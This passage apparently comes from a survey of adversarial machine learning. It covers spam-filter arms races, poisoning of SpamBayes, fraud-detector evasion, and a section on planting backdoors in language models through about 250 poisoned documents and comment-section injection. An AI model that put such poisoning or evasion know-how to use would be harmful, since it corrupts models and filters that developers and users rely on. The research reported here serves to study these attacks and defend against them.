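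Real people often react less sharply. Jagadeesan's group point out that many lenders used a credit score of 620 as a cut-off, but scores from 2003 show no jump there. They proved that if people aim at slightly wrong thresholds, with errors that vary from person to person, stable points exist again, even when some people don't react. Another of their examples did show sharp jumps. Marks in New York's school leaving exams bunched just above the pass marks until reforms in 2012, because teachers were adjusting them. The teachers knew the threshold and controlled the input, as does a spammer who has probed a filter.

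A newer result replaces the limit on the reaction with a different condition. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of what the classifier predicts doesn't depend on the classifier. For a video site that predicts viewing time, this might be the quality of each video. In the simplest version, average viewing time is the quality plus β times the old prediction, and training includes a penalty of strength δ on large predictions. The update is then

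new prediction = (quality + β × old prediction)/(1 + δ)

If β is 2 and there is no penalty, the old prediction counts double in every round and the predictions grow without limit. With δ = 4, it counts for only two fifths in each round, and the predictions settle at one third of each video's quality, which is too low but still ranks the videos correctly. A spam filter could benefit in the same way from any feature whose meaning doesn't depend on the filter in use, such as a working address that spam needs. If opponents can imitate legitimate mail in every feature, no such feature exists.

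### Guarantees for any sequence of inputs

Another approach makes no assumption about the input distribution. The defender keeps N candidate rules and uses one in each of T rounds. After each round, the defender learns which rules would have been wrong and reduces their weights. Seldin's *Machine Learning* calls one such method Hedge. It multiplies a rule's weight by e^(−η) for each error, where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The defender picks the next rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

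Regret is the defender's total number of errors minus the number that the best single rule would have made on the same inputs. With η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret is at most

√(T ln N / 2)

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) credits this bound to a 2006 book by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. The bound holds for every sequence of inputs, including one an opponent chooses, as long as the opponent can't see each random pick in advance. Over 10,000 rounds, it allows about 107 more errors than the best of 10 rules makes (roughly 1 per cent of the rounds), or 186 more than the best of 1,000 rules.

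The defender is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best of the ten candidate rules. If opponents have found a way past all ten, the defender can meet that guarantee and still do badly.

Another limitation is that regret compares strategies on the same inputs, even though a different strategy might have drawn different attacks. In the earlier inspection example, the defender loses 3 from an undetected attack on channel A and 1 from an undetected attack on channel B. Suppose the opponent watches for a while and then always attacks the channel the defender leaves open. A defender who inspects A every day loses 1 a day to attacks on B. Inspecting B would have prevented all of those losses, so after 100 days the regret is 100. But if the defender had inspected B every day, the opponent would have attacked A, and the defender would have lost 300.

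Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret instead, which compares the defender's loss with the loss from a fixed choice after the opponent had reacted to it. In the example, inspecting A every day has no policy regret, because it is the better of the two fixed choices. They also show that ordinary regret can be low even when the defender does badly. If the opponent responds to one particular action by making every action equally bad, a defender who keeps repeating that action loses every round but has almost no ordinary regret.

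No method can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. The proof uses an opponent who looks only at the defender's opening move. If the defender opens with one particular action, they lose 1 in every later round whatever they do; otherwise they lose nothing. For any opening the defender might choose, there is an opponent of this kind who punishes it, and the defender can't recover by changing their later moves.

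Guarantees are possible if the opponent reacts only to the last m rounds. The defender can then repeat each action for a block of rounds much longer than m, so that most of the block shows how the opponent responds to that action. With a fixed number of possible actions, policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average per round shrinks towards zero. But the assumption of limited memory may not hold for real opponents, because a defender who has once revealed which features a classifier uses can't rely on everyone forgetting them.

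### When opponents write the training data

A defender who retrains on incoming mail lets strangers write part of the training set. Frequent updates give attackers less time to exploit a weakness, but they also leave the defender less time to check the new data for poisoned examples.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested this on SpamBayes. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example weekly, on all the mail it receives. The attacker can write the text of messages but not their headers, and the defender correctly labels every attack message as spam.

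That correct label is what does the damage. The attacker fills messages with ordinary words, and the filter learns that those words are signs of spam. SpamBayes starts from this score for each word:

score = N_H × N_S(word) / [N_H × N_S(word) + N_S × N_H(word)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(word) and N_H(word) are the numbers that contain the word. A word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0.09, which makes it a sign of legitimate mail. After 101 attack messages that all contain the word are added to the training data, its score rises to 0.83.

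Nelson's group trained the filter on 10,000 real messages, half of them spam, and added messages that each contained the 90,000 most common words from internet discussion groups. When these made up 1 per cent of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The added messages were so long that, at 2 per cent of the training messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A defender who checked message length might notice them, though the group thought an attacker could adapt.

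A more selective attack aims to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam that contains words the bid is likely to use. In tests, when the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed only 30 per cent of the words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60 per cent of the 20 target messages.

"Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter" describes two defences against attackers who send emails designed to corrupt a filter's training data. The first measures the effect of each new message by training small filters with and without it, and rejects messages that do too much harm. It caught every attack message stuffed with common words and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't recognise attacks meant to block a particular legitimate message, because that message hadn't arrived yet and the harm didn't show up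 in the tests. The second defence resets the filter's thresholds after each round of training. This stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it also made the filter class almost all real spam as "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1 per cent of the training data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that targeted attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data. They also found that some targets are much harder to poison than others, and that a defender can estimate which ones using only the clean model. The defender can then give extra protection to the targets that are easiest to poison.

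Drift detection can even help an attacker poison the training data. In the set-up Yang's group studied, the defender retrains on the files that the drift detector flags as most unusual. An attacker can add a hidden pattern to harmless programs and upload them to a public file-sharing service from which the defender collects samples. If the programs look unusual enough, the detector selects them for training. They are correctly labelled harmless, but the classifier may learn to treat the pattern as a sign of harmlessness, and the attacker can then add it to malware to disguise it.

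### Poisoning language models

Large language models learn from huge amounts of public text, and a few hundred poisoned documents among it can still change how they behave. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Here, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

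Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs may not be constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison depends on a model's size and how far it has been trained. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) finds that clean data can make poison stronger during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Training one small model on 15,000 poisoned examples alone never produced the planted behaviour, but a single run with 2,500 poisoned examples and 97,500 clean ones produced it at a rate of 92 per cent. Adding clean data did weaken the poison when there were only 500 poisoned examples and so much clean data that the average training batch held less than one of them. Adding clean data is therefore an unreliable defence unless the defender knows roughly how much poison there is.

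An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of doing this through public comment sections. Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of the web pages sampled. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived developers' training-data filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Advertisements would not work, because their content doesn't appear in the text that web crawlers save.

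Evidence is mixed on whether later training removes the poison. Graf's group planted a preference for one company over another, then used clean data to train the models to follow instructions. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15 per cent. Souly's group also found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model was almost undetectable after the initial training, with a success rate of 0.2 per cent when the attacker had 32 attempts. After the model had learned to follow instructions, the rate was 22.5 per cent, and after two more stages of training it was still 20 per cent. The rate may have risen because the model needs skills from later training before it can carry out what the poison taught it.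 A defender who tests for backdoors only before those stages could miss one that works afterwards.

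## Spam filters: evidence from two decades of mail

In most of the experiments described so far, the spammer was a program that researchers had written to attack a filter. Real spammers may be lazier, or may change their mail for reasons unrelated to filters. Several people have kept archives of spam for years, so researchers can check whether spam changed because filters did.

### Tricks that make sense only against a filter

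Fawcett distinguished two kinds of change in spam. One is change in what spammers sell or pretend. In spring 2002, a burst of messages asked for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank account, and "nigeria" and "assistance" became good evidence of spam. The messages quickly became rarer after the authorities arrested the people responsible, and neither the burst nor its decline depended on filters.

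The other kind of change is an arms race. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which email programs began to block. When filters began to scan the body of a message for words like "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or split words with invisible comments in HTML, the code that formats many emails. Some filters then removed the punctuation and comments before scanning, and counted them as further evidence of spam.

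Tricks like these show that at least some spammers were reacting to filters, because breaking up a word makes it harder to read and has no use except to get past a filter.

*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes a longer exchange between spammers and mail providers, over spam that shows its text as a picture. Spammers first stored the pictures on websites and linked to them. Many providers blocked such links, so spammers put the pictures in the messages. The same picture went out in millions of messages, so providers compared pictures with known examples of spam. Spammers then varied each picture slightly, and some cut it into pieces that the recipient's email program put back together.

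### Six filters and 2.2 million spam messages

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues measured how much spam had changed by running old and new filters on old and new spam (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, 2010). They used SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of rules. Each rule checks for one sign of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and adds to the message's score if that sign is present. The filter classes a message as spam if its total score exceeds a threshold, usually 5. In each release, the developers add rules for new tricks and drop those that are no longer useful. Version 3.2.0, from January 2007, added 367 rules and dropped 231.

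The group ran six releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2,223,353 messages that arrived at trap addresses between 1998 and 2010. Nobody uses a trap address for real mail, so everything it receives is spam. The group turned off the rules that consult outside lists of known spammers, because old copies of those lists were not always available.

For each release, they counted how many of its new rules the average message matched in each year. This number fell after the release date for all but the newest release, which had been out for only eight months when the data ended. They also identified which release had the most rules that matched each message. Version 3.2.0 was the best match for more than 65 per cent of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30 per cent of the spam from 2007, the year it came out. They concluded that spammers had quickly abandoned tactics that the new release detected.

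The fall from 65 to 30 per cent probably exaggerates how much version 3.2.0 declined. It was compared with the 2009 release, whose developers had been able to study the spam of 2007 and 2008, so it could lose first place without catching any less spam.

The collection also changed. Wang, Irani and Pu (2013), in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, used a later version of the same archive. They report that its owner, Bruce Guenter, attributed a spike in 2006 to one trap with a "wild-card" address. Most of the extra messages were duplicates of other spam, and the trap was not used after 2006. If the 2010 study included those duplicates, some of the spam that disappeared in 2007 disappeared because the trap closed.

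A more direct measure is how much spam each release would have blocked. Calais Guerra's group sorted the messages into four clusters by which releases classed them as spam. The bottom row of this table is the average of the other rows, weighted by cluster size.

| Cluster | Share of all messages | 2002 release | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
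| Common from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All messages | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

The third cluster fits the pattern of an arms race. It made up less than 10 per cent of spam each year until 2007, then grew while version 3.2.0 was missing all of it. The second cluster does not fit this pattern. Version 3.2.0 caught all of it from January 2007, but it still made up almost half of all spam three years later, so its senders had either not noticed or not cared that it was being caught.

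### Extinction and co-existence

Pu and Webb (2006) had already tracked individual spamming techniques in the same archive and borrowed two terms from biology. They called it extinction when use of a technique declined to zero or nearly zero, and co-existence when spammers kept using a technique even though filters detected it.

Calais Guerra and colleagues give examples of spam techniques that declined after SpamAssassin added a rule against them and of techniques that survived. Subject lines in capital letters appeared in 13 per cent of spam before the rule and 1 per cent afterwards. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1 per cent to 5 per cent after a rule appeared. A detected technique may survive because breaking a single rule usually isn't enough to get a message blocked, as long as its total score stays below 5.

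Use of a spam technique can also start to decline before the release of the filter rule credited with stopping it. The use of HTML to disguise words peaked in 2003 and began to decline at the end of that year. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to filters, and Calais Guerra's group agreed, citing rules that SpamAssassin introduced against the technique in 2004. But SpamAssassin released those rules in September, about nine months after the decline began. Other filters may have detected the technique earlier, or spammers may have had another reason to give it up.

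Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 other spam messages from 2003 to 2007.

| | Extinct | Co-existing | Fluctuating or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and Webb | 48% | 13% | 39% |
| Irwin and Friedman | 51% | 31% | 18% |

Both studies found that about half of the techniques went extinct, but this may be a coincidence. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, and they counted a technique as extinct even if it had never appeared in the collection.

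### The claim that rapid change is a myth

In *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a report to other anti-spam researchers, Terry Sullivan reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that spam changes very slowly. Sullivan had analyzed about 2,500 spam messages collected over two and a half years. The nearest thing to volatility was a "punctuated equilibrium", in which long stable periods end in short bursts of change.

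Sullivan presented the full analysis in 2004 as *The Myth of Spam Volatility*. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan recorded which SpamAssassin rules each message matched, then used principal component analysis to condense these records into a few combined measurements while keeping as much of the variation as possible. Two combined measurements kept 86 per cent of the variation. The one that accounted for 70 per cent did not change over time, while the one that accounted for 16 per cent did.

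Montanaro (2004) soon objected to the result on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list (*spambayes-dev Digest, Vol 12, Issue 15*), pointing out that keeping 86 per cent of the variation isn't the same as detecting 86 per cent of spam, and that a useful filter has to detect more than 99 per cent. The analysis also left out legitimate mail, so it couldn't measure false positives. Juntunen (2004), who had supplied the messages, agreed in the same thread that this wasn't a better way of filtering. The claim was only that spammers change their techniques more slowly than people assume.

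Sullivan's sample was too small to show much of what the later study looked for. It averaged about 83 messages a month, all from one person's mail, so a trick used in 5 per cent of spam would appear in about four messages a month. A trick could rise and fall within a few months without leaving a clear trace.

The two studies also measured different things. Variation between messages includes differences between messages sent on the same day, such as one in plain text and one in HTML. Sullivan's figures therefore suggest that spam messages differed from each other much more than one year's spam differed from the next. The changes from year to year could still be the ones that matter to a filter. In the Ling-Spam experiment, adding a few innocent words got every message past naive Bayes.

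Later evidence on slow change is hard to interpret. Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained filters on spam from single years and tested them on spam from 2000 to 2016. The filter trained on spam from 2000 soon lost accuracy, while those trained on 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well on nearly every year. But all the legitimate mail came from one company, Enron, and dated from around 2000 and 2001. Some of the strongest signs of legitimate mail were first names such as "daren", so the filters may have been recognising Enron's mail more than spam.

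### Separating reaction from drift

Calais Guerra's group had far more data than Sullivan, but their main result has another explanation. Developers write rules from spam they have already seen, and every release except the oldest worked best on spam from the year before it came out. Rules chosen because they fit this year's spam will usually fit next year's less well, even if no spammer has heard of the filter. A rule against the playing-card spam of April 2003 would have stopped matching within months because the campaign ended.

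To separate drift from spammers' reaction to the filter, a defender could write rules for 100 current tricks, let a random 50 of them help block mail, and have the other 50 only count matches in secret. Drift should affect both sets equally. Suppose the average trick in each set appears in 10 per cent of spam at the start. If a year later the secretly counted tricks are down to 7 per cent and the others to 2 per cent, drift accounts for 3 points of the second set's 8-point fall and reaction for the other 5. This could still underestimate reaction, because a spammer who switches software to escape one rule may also drop some of the secretly counted tricks.

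Two records come fairly close to this comparison. The first, *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), is a SpamAssassin developer's blog post that follows one rule through its publication. The rule looked for an unusual format in the line that separates the parts of a message, and it matched 17 per cent of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. Anyone could read it in the public source code from May 2004, but it was not released until September. The share of spam it caught stayed about level for those four months and fell slightly faster after the release, but the rule was still catching a good portion in May 2005.

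The post suggests that spammers were slow to respond because many used pirated software and couldn't get updates, and because SpamAssassin's users were a less attractive target than the customers of a large provider such as AOL.

The second record is from Hotmail, a large provider. In 2003, 5 per cent of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced ordinary letters with their numeric HTML codes, which look normal on the screen. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so the trick is easy to detect. Goodman and colleagues report that spammers abandoned it shortly after Hotmail and others began to look for it, and by 2004 its share had fallen to zero. Over the same period, the share of spam using HTML comments and tags to break up words, which can be much harder to detect, rose from 7 to 15 per cent.

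This is the best evidence that filters changed spam. Seasons and fashions in what spammers sell can't easily explain why one way of hiding a word disappeared while another became twice as common. The evidence covers only two tricks, and the one to detect wasn't chosen at random, but it agrees with the company's other observations. Spammers adapted within a week to some filtering techniques that had worked well on a broad range of old mail. They could open Hotmail accounts and send themselves test messages until one got through, which also helps explain why they reacted faster to Hotmail's filters than to SpamAssassin.

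Legitimate mail provides another check because its senders aren't trying to fool the filter. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) trained a filter on progressively older messages from two people's mailboxes, varying the age of the spam and the legitimate mail separately. In one mailbox, old legitimate mail did more harm than old spam. In the other, old spam did more harm for much of the period. Some of the harm from old training data therefore comes from ordinary drift.

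In the second mailbox, the age of the training data made little difference. The filter would rate a random legitimate message as more like spam than a random spam message about 1.5 times in 10,000 with fresh training data and 2.5 times in 10,000 with data about ten months old, a difference small enough to be chance. Goodman's group, by contrast, found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail only a few weeks old.

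The experiment also showed a risk in updating only half of the training data. When the researchers combined new spam with old legitimate mail, the filter blocked large amounts of recent legitimate mail, because it had learned to treat recent dates, server names and other signs of a new message as signs of spam. Mixing old and new data worked much better after the researchers removed most of these signs.

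### Spam written by language models

Language models have made it easier to write and reword messages. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied malicious emails received by customers of the security company Barracuda between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimate that AI was writing 51 per cent of spam by the end of that period. Hipolito (2025) reports in *Over half of spam emails now generated by AI, new study finds* that the share was only 14 per cent for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Channel Insider that such fraud needs more careful tailoring to the victim, but that AI's share was rising steadily.

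It is less clear that filters caused this change. Wei Hao, another researcher on the study, told TechRepublic that attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors. Cidon, more cautiously, told Columbia Magazine that the emails' polished English had likely helped them get past filters. Polished English also makes a message more convincing to its reader, and spammers might have adopted a cheap writing tool regardless of filters. But the study did find attackers testing variations of the same scam to see which worked best, which resembles the searches Lowd and Meek simulated.

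Scams have changed less than their wording. They still rely on urgency, impersonation and the promise of money or the threat of losing it, so a detector trained on older mail can still be useful. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector trained only on ordinary mail and traditional phishing, meaning emails that try to steal passwords or money. On 333 phishing emails that language models had written for particular victims, it achieved an F1 score of 91 per cent, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The test used a fixed set of emails, so it didn't measure how the detector would do against someone who kept rewriting a message until it got through.

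Attackers can now also personalise messages in bulk. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes 17,916 emails that five language models wrote based on people's public social media posts. The researchers rated over 98 per cent of GPT-4's emails as persuasive. They rated 96 per cent of the emails from Gemma, a model that anyone can download, as persuasive, but only 59 per cent as credible. These ratings of the text don't show how many of the emails would pass a filter. Attackers now have access to much stronger models than GPT-4.

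Using a language model as the filter does not remove the old weaknesses. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters built from two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT, by adding "magic words" to spam to mislead them. This is essentially the same attack that worked on word-counting filters twenty years earlier. When the words came at the very beginning of the message, the filters missed all of the spam in both data sets. Words at the end had a mixed effect, because the model had already processed the rest of the message. GPT-2 and BERT are tiny by current standards, and larger models may resist the attack better.

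### Why filters remain useful

Spam grew from about 10 per cent of all email in 1998 to as much as 80 per cent by 2007. But Goodman and colleagues report that only a small fraction of it reached users, and that it had become more of an annoyance to them than a threat.

This is partly because many spammers keep using old tricks. In 2010, the newest SpamAssassin release was the best match for 60 per cent of spam, but the 2007 release was still the best match for more than 15 per cent. A defender who focuses only on the latest tricks can let old ones through again. The 2009 release caught none of the oldest cluster in the table above, while the 2007 release caught a third. Calais Guerra and colleagues therefore suggest combining old and new filters.

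Spam can change constantly without becoming harder to filter. In public trials that Cormack organised, old and new filters did about equally well on old and new mail. Goodman's group could not tell whether spammers were making progress or just rotating between techniques. The simulated spammer in Dalvi's repeated game did rotate between techniques.

Fast updates limit how long each trick works. Microsoft trained its first spam filter on mail from 20 people and left it unchanged for many months. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and could train a new filter in about an hour. But attackers can poison a filter that retrains on incoming mail, as the attack on SpamBayes showed.

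Combining different kinds of tests makes spam harder to disguise. A spammer who finds wording that beats a learned filter wants to send it to millions of people, but a second program can recognise copies of known spam. The spammer then has to vary every message while keeping each version innocent enough to pass the first filter. Language models make this variation much easier, so defenders have more reason to use evidence that doesn't depend on the text.

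A message's origin is one such kind of evidence, because spammers can change their wording more easily than the computers they send from. Ramachandran and Feamster (2006), in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, collected over 10 million spam messages in 18 months at a domain that had no real users. About 80 per cent came from network addresses that were already on at least one of eight blacklists (shared lists of known spam sources) when the messages arrived. The domain received no legitimate mail, so this figure does not show how much legitimate mail the blacklists would have blocked.

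Spammers adapted to blacklists too. They sent much of their mail through other people's infected computers, which they could rent for as little as $3 a month each. Most of these computers sent the domain fewer than 100 messages in 18 months, and about three quarters were active only once, for less than two minutes. Blacklisting an address does little good if it never sends anything again. Ramachandran and Feamster expected blacklists to become less effective and suggested treating whole ranges of addresses with suspicion, since most spam came from a few ranges.

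Martins da Cruz and Cormack also found evidence for looking beyond the text. In one of their mailboxes, removing the headers, which record how a message was created and delivered, increased the filter's error from 0.02 to 0.6 per cent. In the other, as the training data aged, a filter that used only message bodies lost accuracy faster than one that used only headers.

Sender addresses are easy to forge, so a filter that trusts familiar senders needs a way to check them. SenderID and DKIM let the receiving server check whether a message comes from the domain it names. When SenderID first came out, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and used SenderID to verify that their spam came from those domains. But these systems are meant to let a filter keep a reliable record of how each domain has behaved. A spammer can verify a new domain in minutes, but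 it has no history of sending wanted mail, and the spammer can no longer use the reputation of a company such as Amazon by forging its address.

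## Fraud detectors: opponents who change their target

A spammer who can't get past a mail filter has to disguise the mail better, because an advertisement earns nothing until it reaches an inbox. Someone with stolen card details can disguise a purchase, but they can also try a different shop, use the card in a country with weaker checks, or stop using cards and persuade account holders to send them money. A bank may therefore see one kind of fraud fall only because the thieves have moved to another.

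### How a detector scores a payment

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of a card payment into two kinds. Raw features describe the payment itself, such as the amount or the merchant's country. Aggregated features summarise earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal. The card's history is needed to tell whether a £400 purchase, for example, is unusual for that card.

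He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Ant International, a large payment company, checks payments for fraud. The company first applies fixed rules and a blacklist. Software then collects the features, and a model turns them into a risk score. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the company allows 250 milliseconds for the whole process. The company intervenes in only the riskiest 0.5 per cent of payments, because interventions inconvenience honest customers.

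Fraud is much rarer than spam. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a public collection of 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. A detector that approved every payment would be 99.8 per cent accurate on this collection.

Because fraud is rare, even a good warning sign mostly flags honest customers. He and colleagues looked for a pattern of rapidly retrying with several cards after being rejected. It matched 3.95 per cent of payment histories that ended in fraud and 0.25 per cent of those that didn't. At those rates, the 2013 collection would contain about 19 matching frauds and 711 matching legitimate payments.

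### Labels that arrive late or never

People can usually recognise spam as soon as they open it, but a bank often learns of a fraud only when a cardholder notices an unfamiliar payment and disputes it. Han and colleagues measured this delay for payments from April and May 2026. Of the frauds on record by late October, 66 per cent were known within 30 days of the payment, 86 per cent within 60 days and 94 per cent within 90.

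Suppose a bank eventually hears of 1,000 frauds from a normal month, about 655 of them within 30 days. If an attack raises fraud by half, the bank hears of about 983 within 30 days, which is still fewer than the final total for a normal month. Comparing the new count with earlier 30-day counts can show the increase, but the bank still has to wait 30 days.

In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing detector at eBay, set to catch 80 per cent of fraud by value. Fraud made up 61 per cent of the value it flagged in April 2026 and 19 per cent in May. They attribute such differences to a changing mix of fraud but don't say whether fraudsters were reacting to the detector.

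One way to catch up is to train the detector on investigators' findings. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines two classifiers. One learns from old payments whose labels have settled, and the other from recent payments that investigators checked after an alert. But a new method of fraud that raises no alerts won't appear in either set of training data until cardholders complain.

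Blocked payments are harder to label because they can't lead to a chargeback. Qu and colleagues had 2.06 million labelled payments to train on and 3.91 million blocked ones without labels. Suppose a bank blocks 500 payments and later hears of 100 frauds among those it approved. Its records don't show how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent. If 400 were, the detector caught 80 per cent of all fraud and turned away 100 honest customers. If only 100 were, it caught 50 per cent and turned away 400 honest customers.

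*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are late from labels that are missing because of the detector's decision. Late labels only make the measured error out of date, provided that neither the decision nor the true label affects which labels arrive and when. Labels missing because of the decision bias the measured error, and waiting longer won't correct that bias.

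Missing labels can also undo a defence. Suppose a detector learns to block all large gift card purchases made at night. These purchases then no longer appear in the labelled data. A new model trained only on approved payments has no examples showing that they are dangerous, so it may let them through.

Qu and colleagues tried to fill the gap by also training their detector on blocked payments, rewarding it for blocking those that another model scored as risky. At the setting that caught 80 per cent of fraud by value, 55 per cent of the value it flagged was fraudulent, compared with 50 per cent for a version trained only on approved payments. The advantage was less consistent from month to month at settings that caught more fraud. The risk scores were only another model's estimates, and the test needed labelled payments.

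A more direct remedy is to let some suspicious payments through and see which turn out to be fraudulent. For eight weeks in 2026, Han and colleagues had three models score payments to small and medium-sized merchants without intervening. The 0.5 per cent of payments that the new model rated riskiest contained 30 per cent of the fraud, compared with 7 per cent for the type of model the company had used before. The test let through fraud that the models could otherwise have stopped.

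### How fraudsters react to a rejection

Fraudsters get feedback much sooner than banks do. In one case that Han and colleagues traced, the system rejected a payment, and the fraudster tried again from the same device with a different card. After a second rejection, the fraudster changed both the card and the device. The third attempt went through, two minutes after the first.

This case came from a cluster of similar histories. In the cluster, 96 per cent of the follow-up attempts the group examined were at the same merchant, and the median gap between attempts was about five minutes. In the comparison histories, the figures were 71 per cent and nearly 23 hours. This is more direct evidence of adaptation than the spam archives provide, because each change comes minutes after a particular decision. However, honest customers also try another card when one fails, and the cluster included some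 legitimate histories.

Other fraudsters slowly build up ordinary-looking activity on an account before misusing it, a tactic Han and colleagues call account warming. This gives them some control over the history the detector relies on.

He and colleagues trained a program to imitate how fraudsters choose the next card, device, amount and waiting time after each approval or rejection, then added the program's artificial fraud to the detectors' training data. In a 30-day trial on live payments, one detector ranked 44 per cent of fraud among the riskiest 2 per cent of payments, up from 41 per cent. The company found 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented another $9,738 in losses. A small amount of artificial fraud worked best, as with the artificial spam in Benfield's experiments. In earlier tests, the detector caught the most fraud when the artificial examples equalled 2.5 per cent of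 the original training data.

### Experiments on evading a fraud model

Fok and colleagues trained a simple detector on the 2013 payments and gave the attacker full access to it. For each fraud the detector had caught, the attack moved every feature by 2.2 in whichever direction made the payment look more legitimate. The share of frauds caught fell from 92 to 56 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 99 per cent. Of the 36 altered frauds that got through, 34 also fooled a random forest, a detector that combines the votes of many decision trees.

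A fraudster could not simply copy this attack. To protect cardholders, the publishers of the data had replaced every feature except time and amount with 28 mathematical mixtures of the originals. Outsiders can't tell what purchase, if any, would move all the mixtures by 2.2, so a thief may have no way to exploit the detector's blind spots.

Lunghi and colleagues assume that a thief can choose some features, such as the amount, knows others but can't change them, and can't see the rest, such as the card's earlier payments. Their attacking program starts with no information about the detector. It submits a fraud, receives the result, and adjusts its next attempt. They measure success by the share of all attempted frauds that the detector accepts, including those made while the program was still learning.

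The table gives the results on artificial payment data. The detectors were a random forest and a neural network, and fixed rules also rejected payments with extreme values.

| History hidden from the program | Random forest, first 300 attempts | Random forest, 4,000 attempts | Neural network, first 300 attempts | Neural network, 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the program sets every feature) | 15% | 75% | 72% | 89% |
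| Terminal's | 12% | 53% | 64% | 91% |
| Customer's | 32% | 74% | 79% | 92% |
| Both | 24% | 28% | 80% | 97% |

The bottom row is closest to the situation of a thief with a newly stolen card. Hiding both histories protected the random forest well but gave the neural network no protection. In an ordinary test the two models had each caught about four frauds in five, so a bank that compared them only on old fraud would have had no reason to prefer the random forest.

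A thief who learned by trial and error would lose many cards, because in this set-up a rejected payment also blocks the card. With both histories hidden, the thief would lose about 60 cards in the first 300 attempts against the neural network and 228 against the random forest. All 4,000 attempts against the random forest would use up 2,880 cards.

The detectors also never changed and gave each verdict immediately. Real fraudsters face more uncertainty, according to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023). Investigators may examine a suspicious payment before anyone blocks the card, so an approval doesn't prove that a trick worked. The detector also compares each purchase with the card's own history, so a purchase that succeeds with one card may fail with the next.

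Many fraudsters may not try this hard. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits when they first used a stolen card.

### Moving to another channel

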